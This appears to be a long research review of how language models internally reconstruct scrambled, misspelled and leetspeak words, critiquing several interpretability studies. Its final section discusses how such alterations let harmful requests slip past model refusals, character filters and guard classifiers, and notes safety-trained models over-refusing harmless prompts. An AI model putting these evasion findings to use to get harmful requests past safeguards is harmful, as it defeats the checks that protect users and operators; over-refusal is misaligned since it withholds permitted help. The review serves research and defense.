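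Yu and colleagues compare the extra effort that models and people need to process scrambled text. GPT-3.5-turbo received 46.5% more input tokens and took 18% longer on scrambled passages. The tokenizer adds the extra tokens by splitting unfamiliar strings into more pieces before the model processes them, so they are a property of the input, whereas a reader's longer fixations are a response to it.

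They also averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B over each whole text and compared the averages for clean and altered versions. Accuracy was generally higher for alterations that left the average closer to that of the clean text. These averages can't show whether the model recovered any particular word. The researchers further claim that each model has its own "cognitive pattern", because the layer-by-layer similarities for two datasets had a cosine of 0.9994. However, two lists of similar positive numbers almost always have a high cosine. For example, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9) rank their entries in opposite order and still have a cosine of 0.99.

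### Following a scrambled word through the layers

Unlike the two studies above, *Word Form Matters* followed individual scrambled words through the network, using three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. It drew 20,000 samples from SQuAD, a collection of reading passages with questions, and kept the 7,556 that met its criteria, mainly that the target word was long and had its own token.

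They varied two things, each in five steps from 0 to 1. The first, the scramble ratio, is the share of a word's inner letters that are shuffled, always as one continuous stretch. "Relationship" has ten inner letters, so a ratio of 0.5 shuffles five of them, for example turning "onshi" into "niosh" to give "relatinioshp". In a ten-letter word, a ratio of 0.25 affects only two neighbouring letters, so the mildest scrambling resembles an ordinary typo.

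The second variable was context integrity, the share of the other words that remain. The researchers replaced the rest with underscores to keep the text the same length. In their example at 0.5, the words "due to its good" just before "relatinioshp" become four underscores. At 0, every word except the scrambled one becomes an underscore.

For all 25 combinations, they computed SemRecScore, the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the scrambled word and the clean word, at each layer. At the first layer, even mildly scrambled words had almost no similarity to the clean ones. The similarity grew with depth, and by the last layer words with a scramble ratio of 0.25 had recovered almost completely, while fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5. The researchers also give this difference as 30%, which would put the mildly scrambled words nearer 0.7 or 0.8 than 1.

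Removing context changed the curves very little. At a ratio of 0.25, the curves for different context levels almost coincided, with a slight drop only when no context remained. In the 3B model, they were also nearly identical for fully scrambled words. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same patterns. The researchers conclude that models reconstruct a scrambled word mainly from its form (its letters and their arrangement) and that context plays a minimal role.

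In the 70B model, the cosine similarity for heavily scrambled words levelled off and then fell somewhat in the last two layers, whereas in the 1B and 3B models it kept rising. The researchers suggest that larger models treat badly scrambled words as unrelated words instead of reconstructing them. The drop is weak evidence for this, because cosine similarity is a less reliable guide to behaviour in the last layers. The behavioural evidence also conflicts with the suggestion. When Yu and colleagues asked models to correct text with shuffled inner letters, Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.9% and Llama-3.1-8B only 54.7%.

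The researchers also measured the score inside each layer of the 1B model. The attention step raised the score in the early layers, which agrees with the patching experiments on correctly spelled fragments. The raw output of the feed-forward step often lowered it slightly, so they infer that feed-forward steps can't merge the pieces of a word.

That inference conflicts with the patching results, in which a feed-forward step closed about half the gap to the clean word. The conflict probably comes from the measure. If the scrambled word's state is s and the clean word's is c, the feed-forward update that completes the recovery is c − s, which need not resemble the update the clean word receives at the same layer. A useful correction could therefore score low.

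### Heads that attend to the word's own pieces

To see how the models use the letters, the researchers added up the attention that a word's last token pays to all the tokens of the word, itself included:

self-attention(l) = Σ over heads Σ over the word's tokens t of α(last, t)

The total rose with the scramble ratio in every layer and model. It rose and fell across the layers in the smaller models, and it increased near the last layers in all three. In the 3B model, it followed the same pattern across layers when no context remained. The researchers conclude that models use more computation on badly scrambled words, and that this allocation stays fixed regardless of the available context.

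The sum would rise even if the model's attention didn't change, because a scrambled word may contribute four or five terms, one per token, while a clean word contributes only one. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives 1% to a one-token word and 4% to a four-token word. Dividing by the number of tokens, or comparing scrambled words with clean words split into the same number of tokens, would correct for this.

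In the 1B model, heads 14, 24 and 25 of the last layer focused on the word at every scramble ratio, including zero. An unscrambled word is a single token, so these heads may attend to the current position whatever it contains. Heads 2 and 3 in the lowest layer are better candidates for joining the pieces of a scrambled word, since they attended consistently to the word only when it was scrambled. That fits the informal experiment in which switching off one first-layer head of a 1B Llama model impaired its recovery of words with swapped letters.

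This evidence is all correlational. The researchers didn't switch off any head or patch its output, so they can't tell whether the heads that attend to a scrambled word help recover it. Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments traced the effect to the content that the heads copy, not to the attention weights, which is a further reason for caution.

### How often the letters are not enough

Context can be necessary only when a scrambled word's letters fit more than one word. If a reader ignores the order of inner letters, "form" looks the same as "from", and "except" the same as "expect". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such cases in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English. They put each word's inner letters in alphabetical order, so that two words become identical exactly when they share the same first letter, last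 letter and inner letters.

When the researchers sorted only the interior letters of 1,094,782 distinct words, 1,372 (about 0.12%) became identical to at least one other. When they also sorted the first and last letters, so that "who" and "how" coincide, 13,904 (1.27%) did. They see these small shares as one reason why ignoring letter order does so little damage.

The shares are small because each word is counted once, and most of the million words are rare. The 1,372 words, which include "from", "there" and "could", occur 1,828 times each on average, so they make up about 2.5 million words of running text, or roughly one word in 40. If the first and last letters are sorted too, the same calculation gives about 36 million words, more than a third of the corpus. A reader of scrambled English therefore needs context more often than the vocabulary count suggests.

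To test whether context is enough, Sperduti and Moreo hid each of these words in the sentences that contained it. They used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, to pick the candidate that fitted best. In "I am originally [blank] New York", for example, BERT should pick "from" over "form". It chose the correct word in 96.58% of about 2.6 million sentences, and in 97.01% of 36 million when all the letters could move.

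This result is more about English sentences than about reading scrambled text. BERT received no scrambled letters, and every other word in the sentence was clean, whereas someone reading a fully scrambled page has to work out the context too. BERT also uses the words on both sides of a gap, which the models in the rest of this literature can't do. Because most candidates come in pairs, a rule that always picks the more common word might do well where one of the two is much more frequent. The correlation between a word's frequency and BERT's accuracy was very weak (0.099), but the researchers don't report how that rule would perform.

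BERT did worse on some words than its average suggests. It picked correctly 99.7% of the time for "form" but 39% for "spectre", which it often replaced with "sceptre". Given "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him", it preferred the name "Enrique" to "enquire".

Finally, they trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia to measure how much a model loses if it never learns letter order. One was trained on normal text, one on text with the inner letters of each word sorted, and one on text with all the letters of each word sorted. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the three averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694. The scores differed most on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, at 0.195, 0.106 and 0.072. Training the second model four times as long raised its GLUE average to 0.709, but the third stayed at 0.694. The researchers infer that sorting the inner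 letters only hides information, while sorting all of them destroys some.

The comparison favours the sorted text, because the model trained on normal text didn't get the extra training and might have improved too. Sorting is also an unusually easy kind of scrambling. "Because" always becomes "bacesue", which can have its own token, so the model in effect learns a new but consistent spelling. In real scrambled text, "because" can take many forms, and the model has to recognize them all. The experiment shows a modest loss when letter order is removed, but it doesn't show whether a model can recover a word from an arbitrary scramble.

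### Does context matter?

*Word Form Matters* appears to contradict Tsuji and colleagues, who interpret the typo neurons in middle layers as using context but didn't vary the context. Kaplan and colleagues did vary it, for correctly spelled words split into pieces, and like *Word Form Matters* they found that removing the preceding text made little difference. They used a different method on a different Llama model, which makes it more credible that models recover a word's meaning mainly from its own tokens.

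A result from Cao and colleagues seems to show that context helps. They trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 2 models to predict the answers to questions about scrambled dialogues. The probe did reasonably well when 20% or 50% of the words were scrambled, but largely failed when all of them were, even with the 70B model. The researchers think the intact surrounding words helped the model understand the scrambled ones. An equally good explanation is that the intact words contain many of the answers, so the model needs fewer of the scrambled ones.

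*Word Form Matters* finds that context hardly matters for recovering scrambled words, but this is partly because of the words it tests, which all have at least ten letters and their own token. The letters of a long word usually fit only one English word, so the model needs little context to identify it. A word that long with its own token must also be fairly common, and the model has probably seen misspellings of it in training. The experiment leaves out rare words and short words such as "form", for which one would expect context to matter more.

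The measure could also hide an effect of context. At a scramble ratio of 0.25, the words recover almost completely, so context can add little. Fully scrambled words only reach about 0.5, which leaves room for context to help, so the missing effect in the 3B model is the best evidence for the researchers' claim. Even there, two influences could cancel out. Unscrambled words score close to 1 at every context level, so the clean word used for comparison must come from the same masked text. More context may help the model identify the scrambled word, but it also adds more of the sentence's meaning to the clean word's hidden state, which gives the scrambled word more to match.

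A left-to-right model also can't use all the context that the researchers vary. In the passage about "relatinioshp", the phrase "with the dictator" comes after the word, so it can't change any hidden state within it. Those later words still count towards context integrity, so the usable context differs less between intermediate levels than their values imply, and hardly at all for a word near the start of a passage. This can't fully explain the result, because a context integrity of 0 also removes everything before the word. Unless most target words came very early in their passages, the preceding context added little.

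Later words could still help the model understand the sentence. The hidden states at "with the dictator" can attend to the pieces of "relatinioshp" and combine them with the new context. SemRecScore doesn't measure this, because it compares only the states at the word itself. To test whether later context repairs a misreading, researchers would have to compare the model's predictions further on in the text with and without the words that follow the misspelling.

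Context can be tested directly with scrambled words whose letters fit more than one word. "Conservation" and "conversation" are anagrams that both start with c and end with n, so a scramble such as "cnoestvriaon" could be either. If its hidden state moves towards "conservation" after a passage about wildlife and towards "conversation" after one about a telephone call, the model is using the context. If it ends up in the same place both times, the researchers' claim holds even where context is the only clue.

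### The contrast with human readers

*Word Form Matters* describes human readers as flexible, relying mainly on word form and turning to context when the form isn't enough, and models as fixed. The study included no human readers, so its description of them comes from other research.

That research supports a role for context in human reading. For example, people identify words with swapped letters more easily within sentences. But the studies mostly measure reading times and eye movements, which have no direct counterpart in a transformer, because it passes a clean word's token through the same number of layers as each piece of a scrambled word. Context could make a person faster without changing which word they finally recognize, and the cosine similarity at the last layer would not capture the same benefit in a model.

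Human and model experiments also differ in how much they scramble words. Human experiments often swap a single pair of letters, which is close to the mildest setting in *Word Form Matters*. In that setting, the models recovered the word almost completely and had little to gain from context. The contrast between humans and models should be largest for thoroughly shuffled words, but *Word Form Matters* cites the human ability to infer words from context without measuring it on the same material.

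People can also look ahead, or go back to a word after reading the rest of the sentence, as they did more often in the 2006 experiment. The nearest equivalent in a model is attention from later tokens to earlier ones, which the score doesn't measure. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same scrambled words, both alone and after the same preceding text, and have them name each word. If context then raised people's accuracy on fully scrambled words but not the models', the difference the researchers describe would be real.

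## Leetspeak and other character substitutions

Leetspeak replaces some of a word's letters with digits or symbols of similar shape, as in "c1ock" for "clock", whereas scrambling keeps all the letters. According to Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008), the practice dates to the early 1980s and developed around word filters, passwords, computer games and hacking.

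Leetspeak has no standard form. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a study of how tokenizers split disguised text, uses a fixed table: 4 for A, 8 for B, 3 for E, 6 for G, 0 for O, 5 for S, 7 for T, and 1 for both I and L. *Local Translation Services for Neglected Languages* (Noever, Kalin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes light, medium and hard leetspeak. In the light version, "She just left" becomes "Zh3 juz7 13f7". The medium version also spells out the names of some letters ("5aych3" for "She"), and the hard version picks substitutes at random from a long list.

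Leetspeak differs from the use of look-alike letters from other alphabets, because a reader may never notice a Cyrillic "а", whereas the digit in "c1ock" is plain to see and has a meaning of its own. It also differs from a typing error that puts a random digit into a word, because the 1 in "c1ock" stands for a particular letter. Each character in a cipher also stands for a particular letter, but the pairing is arbitrary, and a reader without the key has to work it out from the text.

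To recover "clock" from "c1ock", a network has to read the digit as a letter, join the pieces, and choose between readings, since 1 is an l in "c1ock" and an i in "c1ty". If the tokenizer splits these words into "c", "1", "ock" and "c", "1", "ty", the network can't make that choice at the digit. Information flows only forwards, so after the same preceding text the hidden state at "1" is identical in both words at every layer. That state could represent both letters, but the network can't choose between them until it reaches "ock" or "ty". Even the whole word can be ambiguous. "Fa1l" can be "fail" or "fall", and Zychlinski and Kainan's table turns both "tail" and "tall" into "7411", which is also an ordinary number.

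The system in *Pixel-KWS* (2026) searches recorded speech for a typed keyword, which it processes as an image, so unlike a language model it can use the resemblance between 1 and l. With eight leetspeak substitutions, it made fewer errors than a version that works on character codes, whatever share of the characters the researchers altered. But some of the substitutes never occurred in the training text, so the character version had no chance to learn that a 3 can be an e, whereas a language model trained on web text has very probably had that chance.

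### How people read digits inside words

People can apparently use the resemblance between digits and letters without any practice. Perea and colleagues showed 24 Spanish students a string for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it consciously, followed by a word, and asked whether the word was real. None of the students knew leetspeak. They took 558 milliseconds to answer when the hidden string was the word itself (MATERIAL), 5 milliseconds longer when it was M4T3R14L, and 41 milliseconds longer when it was M6T2R76L, which has digits in the same places that don't resemble the letters.

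Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, repeated this in English and added letters as substitutes. Before "abandon", the string 484NDON led to faster responses than 676NDON (509 against 530 milliseconds). Replacing A with the similar-looking H and B with R helped much less. Responses took 519 milliseconds after HRHNDON and 527 after DWDNDON, which uses dissimilar letters, and that difference could be chance. Kinoshita and colleagues explain this by competition between possible matches. An H matches the letter H better than it matches A, while a 4 has no better match than A as long as the reader expects only letters.

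Readers of leetspeak still process the digits' numerical values, however. In *Is VIRTU4L Larger Than VIR7UAL?* (2016), García-Orza, Comesaña and colleagues showed people two leetspeak versions of a word in slightly different font sizes and asked which was physically larger. People answered faster when the word in the larger font also contained the larger digit, although the digits were irrelevant to the task. Interference from numerical values may be stronger in a language model, since most digits in its training text are used as numbers.

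### How substitution shortens the tokens

Zychlinski and Kainan measured how finely tokenizers split disguised text by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from the "I have a dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, the same 613 characters take 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

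In one study, researchers disguised each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including leetspeak, and looked for the average token length that best separates ordinary prompts from disguised ones.

| Tokenizer | Dividing line (characters per token) | Accuracy, ordinary text against leetspeak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% |

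For each tokenizer, the accuracy for leetspeak is the same as for the Caesar cipher and two computer encodings. This is probably because practically all the disguised prompts fell below the line, so the only errors were ordinary prompts that also fell below it, and every comparison uses the same ordinary prompts. The two groups are equally large, so an accuracy of 99.6% would mean that about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts fell below the line.

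Leetspeak stood out from ordinary text more than the Caesar cipher did. The t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty, was 590 to 603 for leetspeak and 454 to 513 for the cipher, even though Zychlinski and Kainan's leetspeak table leaves roughly four in ten letters of English text unchanged and the cipher changes them all. The digits probably explain this. "Relationship" becomes "r314710n5h1p", and if a tokenizer keeps digits apart from letters, this splits into at least seven tokens, or at most 1.7 characters per token. The cipher turns letters into other letters, and some of the resulting strings will be in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

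These figures are for prompts in which every letter that has a substitute is replaced. Text with one digit in every tenth word would score much closer to ordinary text. The study tested only tokenizers, so it shows how much joining leetspeak requires but not whether a model can do it. By about layer 6, Llama 2-7B has joined correctly spelled words that were split into six pieces, but nobody seems to have measured this when some of the pieces are digits.

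### Silent recovery and written-out decoding

A model that responds sensibly to "c1ock" may have built a representation of "clock" in its layers while processing the prompt. It may instead have written the word out first, either in its answer or in a passage of reasoning before it. The token "clock" is then part of the model's input, and later positions can attend to it as they would to any correctly spelled word.

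To write the word out, the model still has to predict "clock" internally. But it can do this at the position where it is about to write, with the whole prompt available, and one word at a time. A correct transcription therefore doesn't show that the hidden state at "ock" ever represented "clock". The same limit applies to the sentences GPT-4 restored in Cao and colleagues' scrambling experiment.

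An immediate one-word answer is better evidence that the model recovered the word internally, provided the rest of the question doesn't give the word away. A model could answer "yes" to "Does a c1ock show the time?" without using "c1ock". Only measurements of the hidden states can show where in the network the word emerges.

The translation study by Noever and colleagues examined the written output of small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, trained on pairs of English and leetspeak sentences. They scored the output from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct text. For single words, the score was 0.63 for light leetspeak, 0.37 for medium and 0.23 for hard. The examples printed beside the scores run from English into leetspeak, so the scores may measure how well the networks write leetspeak rather than how well they read it.

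### A cipher solved inside the network

There is good evidence of silent decoding for a harder kind of substitution. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to solve cryptograms, puzzles in which every letter stands for another one throughout the text. The mapping changes from puzzle to puzzle, and there are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible mappings. The model therefore has to infer each mapping from the puzzle's text, whereas in leetspeak it could learn in training that 3 means e.

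ALICE reads a cryptogram as individual characters, lets every position attend to every other, and outputs the whole solution in one pass. It writes no intermediate steps, so all the decoding happens in its hidden states. It got 1.09% of characters wrong on texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% on longer ones. It often made five or more errors on texts shorter than 30 characters, and English cryptograms below about that length have no unique solution.

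Shen and Smith followed the decoding through the model's 12 layers by applying its final output step to the hidden states after each layer. One puzzle has the solution "It takes no imagination to live within your means". After layer 8, the output of one version of the model began "IT TAMEY NO ICARINATION". The common letters e, t, a, o, i and n were already right, while k, m and g were still wrong. By layer 10, the whole sentence was correct.

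Shen and Smith also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the letters of the solution. They used cosine similarity to compare the counts of letter sequences in the probe's output with those in the true text. Single-letter counts matched well from the early layers on, but counts of longer sequences, up to eight letters, matched only in later layers. They conclude that the early layers work on letter frequencies and the later ones on words, much as people solve such puzzles.

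The probe results don't establish this order, because steadily improving accuracy would produce the same pattern. If 70% of letters are right and the errors are independent, all eight letters in a sequence are right only 6% of the time. If 95% of letters are right, that rises to 66%. Accuracy on long sequences would therefore improve last even if the network never changed its method. Single-letter counts are also similar across English texts, so a probe could predict them well even if the network hadn't decoded the puzzle. The layer-by-layer outputs are better evidence, since they show the network getting common letters right before rare ones.

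Shen and Smith also gave ChatGPT with GPT-5, which reasons in text before it answers, one cryptogram whose solution was "Simplicity saves strength". In one conversation the model answered "Understand your limits", which doesn't even have the right word lengths, and in another it found no answer in almost eight minutes. ALICE got all but two letters right. This is a single 23-letter puzzle from 2025, so it is weak evidence about how well models decode text by reasoning in writing. It is no evidence about leetspeak, which leaves many letters in place and uses substitutions that recur across the web.

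ALICE shows that a transformer can decode substituted letters silently when it is trained specifically for that task. An ordinary language model differs in three relevant ways: its tokens often span several characters, its positions can't use later text, and its training only occasionally rewards decoding.

### The comparison that is missing

No study published up to October 2026 appears to compare the hidden states of leetspeak words and their clean versions layer by layer. The closest work is *How Perturbations Propagate* by Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026). They replaced characters in Wikipedia text with random letters, digits and punctuation marks and followed the effect through GPT-2. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether positions that are similar in one set of hidden states are also similar in another. Random characters and keyboard typos changed the hidden states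 more than swapping or shuffling whole tokens did.

Chan and colleagues point out that the measure mixes two effects, because changing characters can also change the number of tokens. The fiftieth token of the damaged text may then belong to a different word from the fiftieth token of the clean text. For the same reason, they limited activation patching to changes that keep the number of tokens constant. Their random characters also carry no information about the letters they replace, whereas leetspeak digits do.

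*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared standard American English with dialect and with noisy text in nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For every kind of change, cosine similarity to the standard text was low at the embeddings, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output. Yet the models were less accurate on dialect than on noise. The same curve for leetspeak would therefore show only that it behaves like altered text in general.

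A suitable experiment could start from words with a token of their own and replace one letter, then two, then three, according to a fixed table. The essential control is the one Perea and colleagues used, unsuitable digits in the same places. The letters that remain in "c9ock" fit "clock", "crock" and "chock", so a model might guess "clock" without reading the digit. If C is the altered word's canonicity, the contribution of the digits after k substitutions is

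gain(k) = C(look-alike digits, k) − C(unsuitable digits, k)

As further controls, the clean state of an unrelated word would set the bottom of the scale, and the clean word split into as many correctly spelled pieces as the leetspeak version would set the top. If the unrelated word scored 0.45, unsuitable digits 0.60, look-alike digits 0.85 and the split clean word 0.95, the remaining letters would account for 0.15 of the rise and the digits' resemblance to letters for 0.25. The last 0.10 would be the score lost by using digits instead of letters.

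Activation patching could show where the network reads the digit. The strings "c1ock" and "c9ock" differ in one character, so their tokens will often line up. Researchers could copy the hidden state at the 1 into the run on "c9ock", one layer at a time, and measure how far the last token's representation moves towards that of "clock". The copy would stop having an effect at the layer by which later tokens have taken in the information from the digit. Copying attention and feed-forward outputs at "ock" would show which components receive and use that information.

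Canonicity has two weaknesses in this setting. A word that ends in a substituted digit might fail because of its last token, as "advanced" does when it is split into "advance" and "d", however the network interpreted the digit. Keeping the last letter intact would avoid that. A model may also recover the word and then predict more leetspeak, as the base models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment imitated what they apparently treated as misspellings. Its late hidden state would then differ from the clean word's even though the model had understood the word, so the experiment would also need a reading from the middle layers, with the logit lens or Patchscopes.

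## What internal recovery means for refusals, text filters and activation monitors

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. If a model can recover "young" from "youneg", one would expect it to refuse a misspelled harmful request as reliably as the same request spelled correctly. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model recovers the meaning of the altered words.
2. Its refusals depend on the meaning of a request, whatever tokens express it.
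3. The recovered meaning reaches the layers and positions that produce a refusal in time to affect them.
4. Those layers respond to the recovered meaning as they respond to the clean words.

Experiments on typos, scrambled words and unusual splits mostly test only whether the model recovers the words. No published study appears to have checked whether models refuse more reliably when they recover a misspelled word in an earlier layer, so the link from recovery to refusal is a hypothesis. Research on refusals suggests several points at which a model could recover a word but still fail to refuse.

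### From recovering a word to refusing a request

Recovery is often partial for both misspelled and scrambled words. A model that recovers most of the words in a request may still miss the one that makes the request harmful. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) asked five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to identify safety-related words in broken-up form. Every model identified some of the words and missed others.

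Refusals may depend on wording as well as meaning. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that five Qwen3.5 models refused harmful prompts less often when certain words were replaced with others. If refusals depend partly on the word itself, a misspelling could make a refusal less likely even when the model recovers the word's meaning.

It is harder to judge whether recovery comes too late to affect refusals. Li, Wu and Liu found that the signal favouring a refusal builds up mainly in the last 30% of the layers. That would be from about layer 22 in a 32-layer model such as Llama 2-7B, while the logit lens works best on misspelled words around layer 15. These figures suggest that recovery happens early enough, but they come from different models.

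However, the network may need the word well before it produces the refusal. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, the middle layers detect harm and later layers write the refusal. Adding the direction that represents harm once, at layer 10, made a refusal more likely for only about two layers. Adding it again at every step of the answer restored refusals at a rate of 0.65. A word recovered after the harm-detecting layers might therefore have no effect, even though the refusal forms later. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that the words Llama-3.2-3B recovered in its later layers hardly affected its answers to ordinary questions.

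The recovered meaning appears at the word's last token, but the model starts its answer from the end of the prompt, so attention must carry the meaning there. Harmfulness and refusal may also be represented at different positions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the request and refusal at the markers after it. If later positions read the altered word before the network has finished rebuilding it, they get an incomplete version, and a correct state at the word itself in a later layer may not repair that.

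Finally, the layers that produce refusals may not respond to a recovered word. Models learn to read misspelled text in pretraining and learn to refuse afterwards, from other examples. Li, Wu and Liu searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately broken-up prompts, though these datasets are only a proxy for the private data that developers use. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023) that a model's capabilities can extend to kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover.

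The closest thing to a direct test is *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which models were taught an artificial, rule-based way of rewriting text that keeps its meaning. The models often did ordinary tasks nearly as well on rewritten text as on clean text, but their unsafe answers increased much more than their task performance fell. An analysis of the responses suggests a real change in behaviour rather than a simple failure to decode the text. This is what one would expect if safety training didn't carry over to the rewritten text, but answers alone can't show where in the network the refusal is lost.

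The experiment can't answer the question for misspellings, because models see typos throughout pretraining, while these models learned the rewriting during the study. The fine-tuning could also have weakened their refusals, although the same gap appeared in two commercial models that learned the rule only from examples in the prompt. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) reports that the hidden states of words respelled by sound match those of the standard spelling up to a certain depth, and that models can fail to refuse even when they understand the text.

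*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studies rewording without changes in spelling. In 13 cases, a model refused one wording of a statement but not another that committed the speaker to the same claim. The researchers took the difference that remained between the two wordings' hidden states at layer 52 and added it to the run in which the model had not refused. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. Because they computed the difference separately for each case, this is close to copying in the hidden state from the refused wording. The result shows that the difference affects refusal, but it shows much less about what the difference represents.

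To test the hypothesis directly for typos, researchers would need versions of the same requests with errors in different places. Each version would need the same number of errors, because more errors could both delay recovery and reduce refusals. Researchers could record the layer at which the lens or Patchscopes first finds each key word, and check whether models refuse more often when recovery happens earlier. Activation patching could then show whether supplying the recovered state at an earlier layer changes the model's decision to refuse.

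If the refusal mechanism has never encountered altered text, the obvious remedy is to train on it, but this can also make models refuse more harmless requests. Li, Wu and Liu trained models on altered harmful requests paired with refusals. In three of the five model families, the models then refused altered requests more often, but also refused many more harmless ones. The training changed only a small set of added weights, so training more of the weights might work better. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar problem when a model has to piece together a harmful aim from fragments of a text. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model always refused when the text stated the aim directly, but refused less reliably when they had to infer it. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before the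 safety training.

Qwen3-4B gave fewer harmful answers to altered requests when it reasoned in writing before answering. Li, Wu and Liu attribute this to the model reconstructing the meaning before it decides. Reasoning may also help because the written-out word is a normal token, the form that safety training covers.

### Not understood, refused or answered

A model given an altered request may understand it and refuse, understand it and answer, or answer without understanding it. These outcomes call for different responses. Misreading the request is a reading problem, and the resulting answer is often useless to the person asking, while answering a request the model understood is a safety problem.

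The overall refusal rate mixes them. If u is the share of requests that the model understands, r its refusal rate on those, and s its refusal rate on the rest, then

refusal rate = u · r + (1 − u) · s

Suppose one model understands 80% of the altered harmful requests, refuses 95% of those and refuses 10% of the ones it doesn't understand. Its overall refusal rate is 0.76 + 0.02, or 78%. A second model that understands every request and refuses 78% of them has the same overall rate, but it understands and answers 22% of the requests, compared with 4% for the first. The term s accounts for refusals of text that the model can't read.

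Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, separately measured whether 25 models understood harmful requests and how they responded. They wrote 120 harmful aims in abstract terms, each in four versions that differed in how much concrete context they gave and whether they named the risk. Each model first wrote out the action, object, goal, context and format of the request, and the researchers scored this from 0 to 4, counting 3 or more as understood. In a separate run, the model answered the prompt.

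Among the 2,335 pairs in which the model understood both wordings, adding concrete context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points. Over all pairs, the rate fell by 16.4 points, so a failure to understand explains little of the change. Among the 766 pairs with perfect scores for both wordings, the drop was only 6.4 points. Some of the 17.5 points may come from small misunderstandings that a score of 3 allows, or the 766 pairs may contain a different mix of requests and models.

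A model may also work out a request's aim when asked to state it but not when answering normally. AI annotators assigned the scores. In an audit that deliberately included many borderline cases, they agreed with human judges 87% of the time on whether the model had understood and 77% on whether it had refused. The two-run design would suit misspellings well, but this study varied only the wording.

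*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a paper from the security company Zenity, provides some evidence on real typing errors. It tested three models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer on 100 prompts, half of them harmful. Each prompt had a clean version, a version with about three small typing errors, and a version with a wrong key in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the responses to the clean and altered versions and judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of the 594 pairs it rated, but that the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%. Depending on the model and type of prompt, 82% to 96% of the responses were equivalent with a few errors, and 50% to 76% were equivalent with errors in every second word.

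On the harmful prompts, the model refused only one version in 27 of 294 pairs. It refused only the altered version in 12 pairs and only the clean one in 15, and most of those 15 involved heavily damaged prompts. A few typos therefore seem to make refusals slightly less consistent without clearly weakening them. The judge had to use the model's response to infer what the model understood, and a short refusal gives little evidence of that.

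### Filters and classifiers that read the text themselves

Operators often add a separate check on the text that users send. The simplest is a filter that works on characters. A list that contains "young" doesn't match "youneg", and the filter can't recover the intended word. It can instead detect signs of alteration, as Zychlinski and Kainan's characters-per-token filter does, but then it can't distinguish harmful altered text from harmless altered text. Ordinary typos are also too common for a filter to block every message that has one. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors.

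A filter can also undo the alterations before it reads the text, which is called normalization. The Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* (2026) uses a program that, among other things, turns look-alike letters into Latin ones and leetspeak digits back into letters. Six kinds of alteration had lowered the classifier's average score from 0.496 to 0.405 (on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms) and changed 8.7% of its decisions. Normalization recovered 0.069 of the roughly 0.09 lost and cut the share of changed decisions to 3.0%. It eliminated the effect of look-alike letters, since each has one obvious replacement. For leetspeak, the score rose from 0.415 to 0.471. The researchers note that the program reverses alterations they had applied themselves, so it would probably do worse on others. Li, Wu and Liu found that normalization worked for some kinds of alteration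 and failed almost entirely for another.

A separate classifier, often called a guard model, has its own tokenizer and hidden states, so it must recover the altered words itself. *PL-Guard* (2025) aims for guard models to treat a clean request and its altered version alike, and provides 900 Polish test items with typing errors, scanning errors and changed accents. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), 12 models that moderated Chinese text lost 6.1 points of accuracy on average when its characters were altered. The average loss stayed between 5.6 and 6.9 points whichever model the researchers left out, so no single weak model explains it.

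Altered text can lead guard models to flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a guard model tested in Russian wrongly flagged 500 of 3,599 altered harmless requests (13.9%), compared with 69 of 4,234 unaltered ones (1.6%). The guard seems to treat alteration partly as a sign of harm, which it could plausibly have learned if harmful examples in its training were often altered. An earlier version missed many harmful requests when the substitutions differed from those in its training. The released version missed far fewer after the researchers made the two sets of substitutions match, but they had also made other changes that may have contributed.

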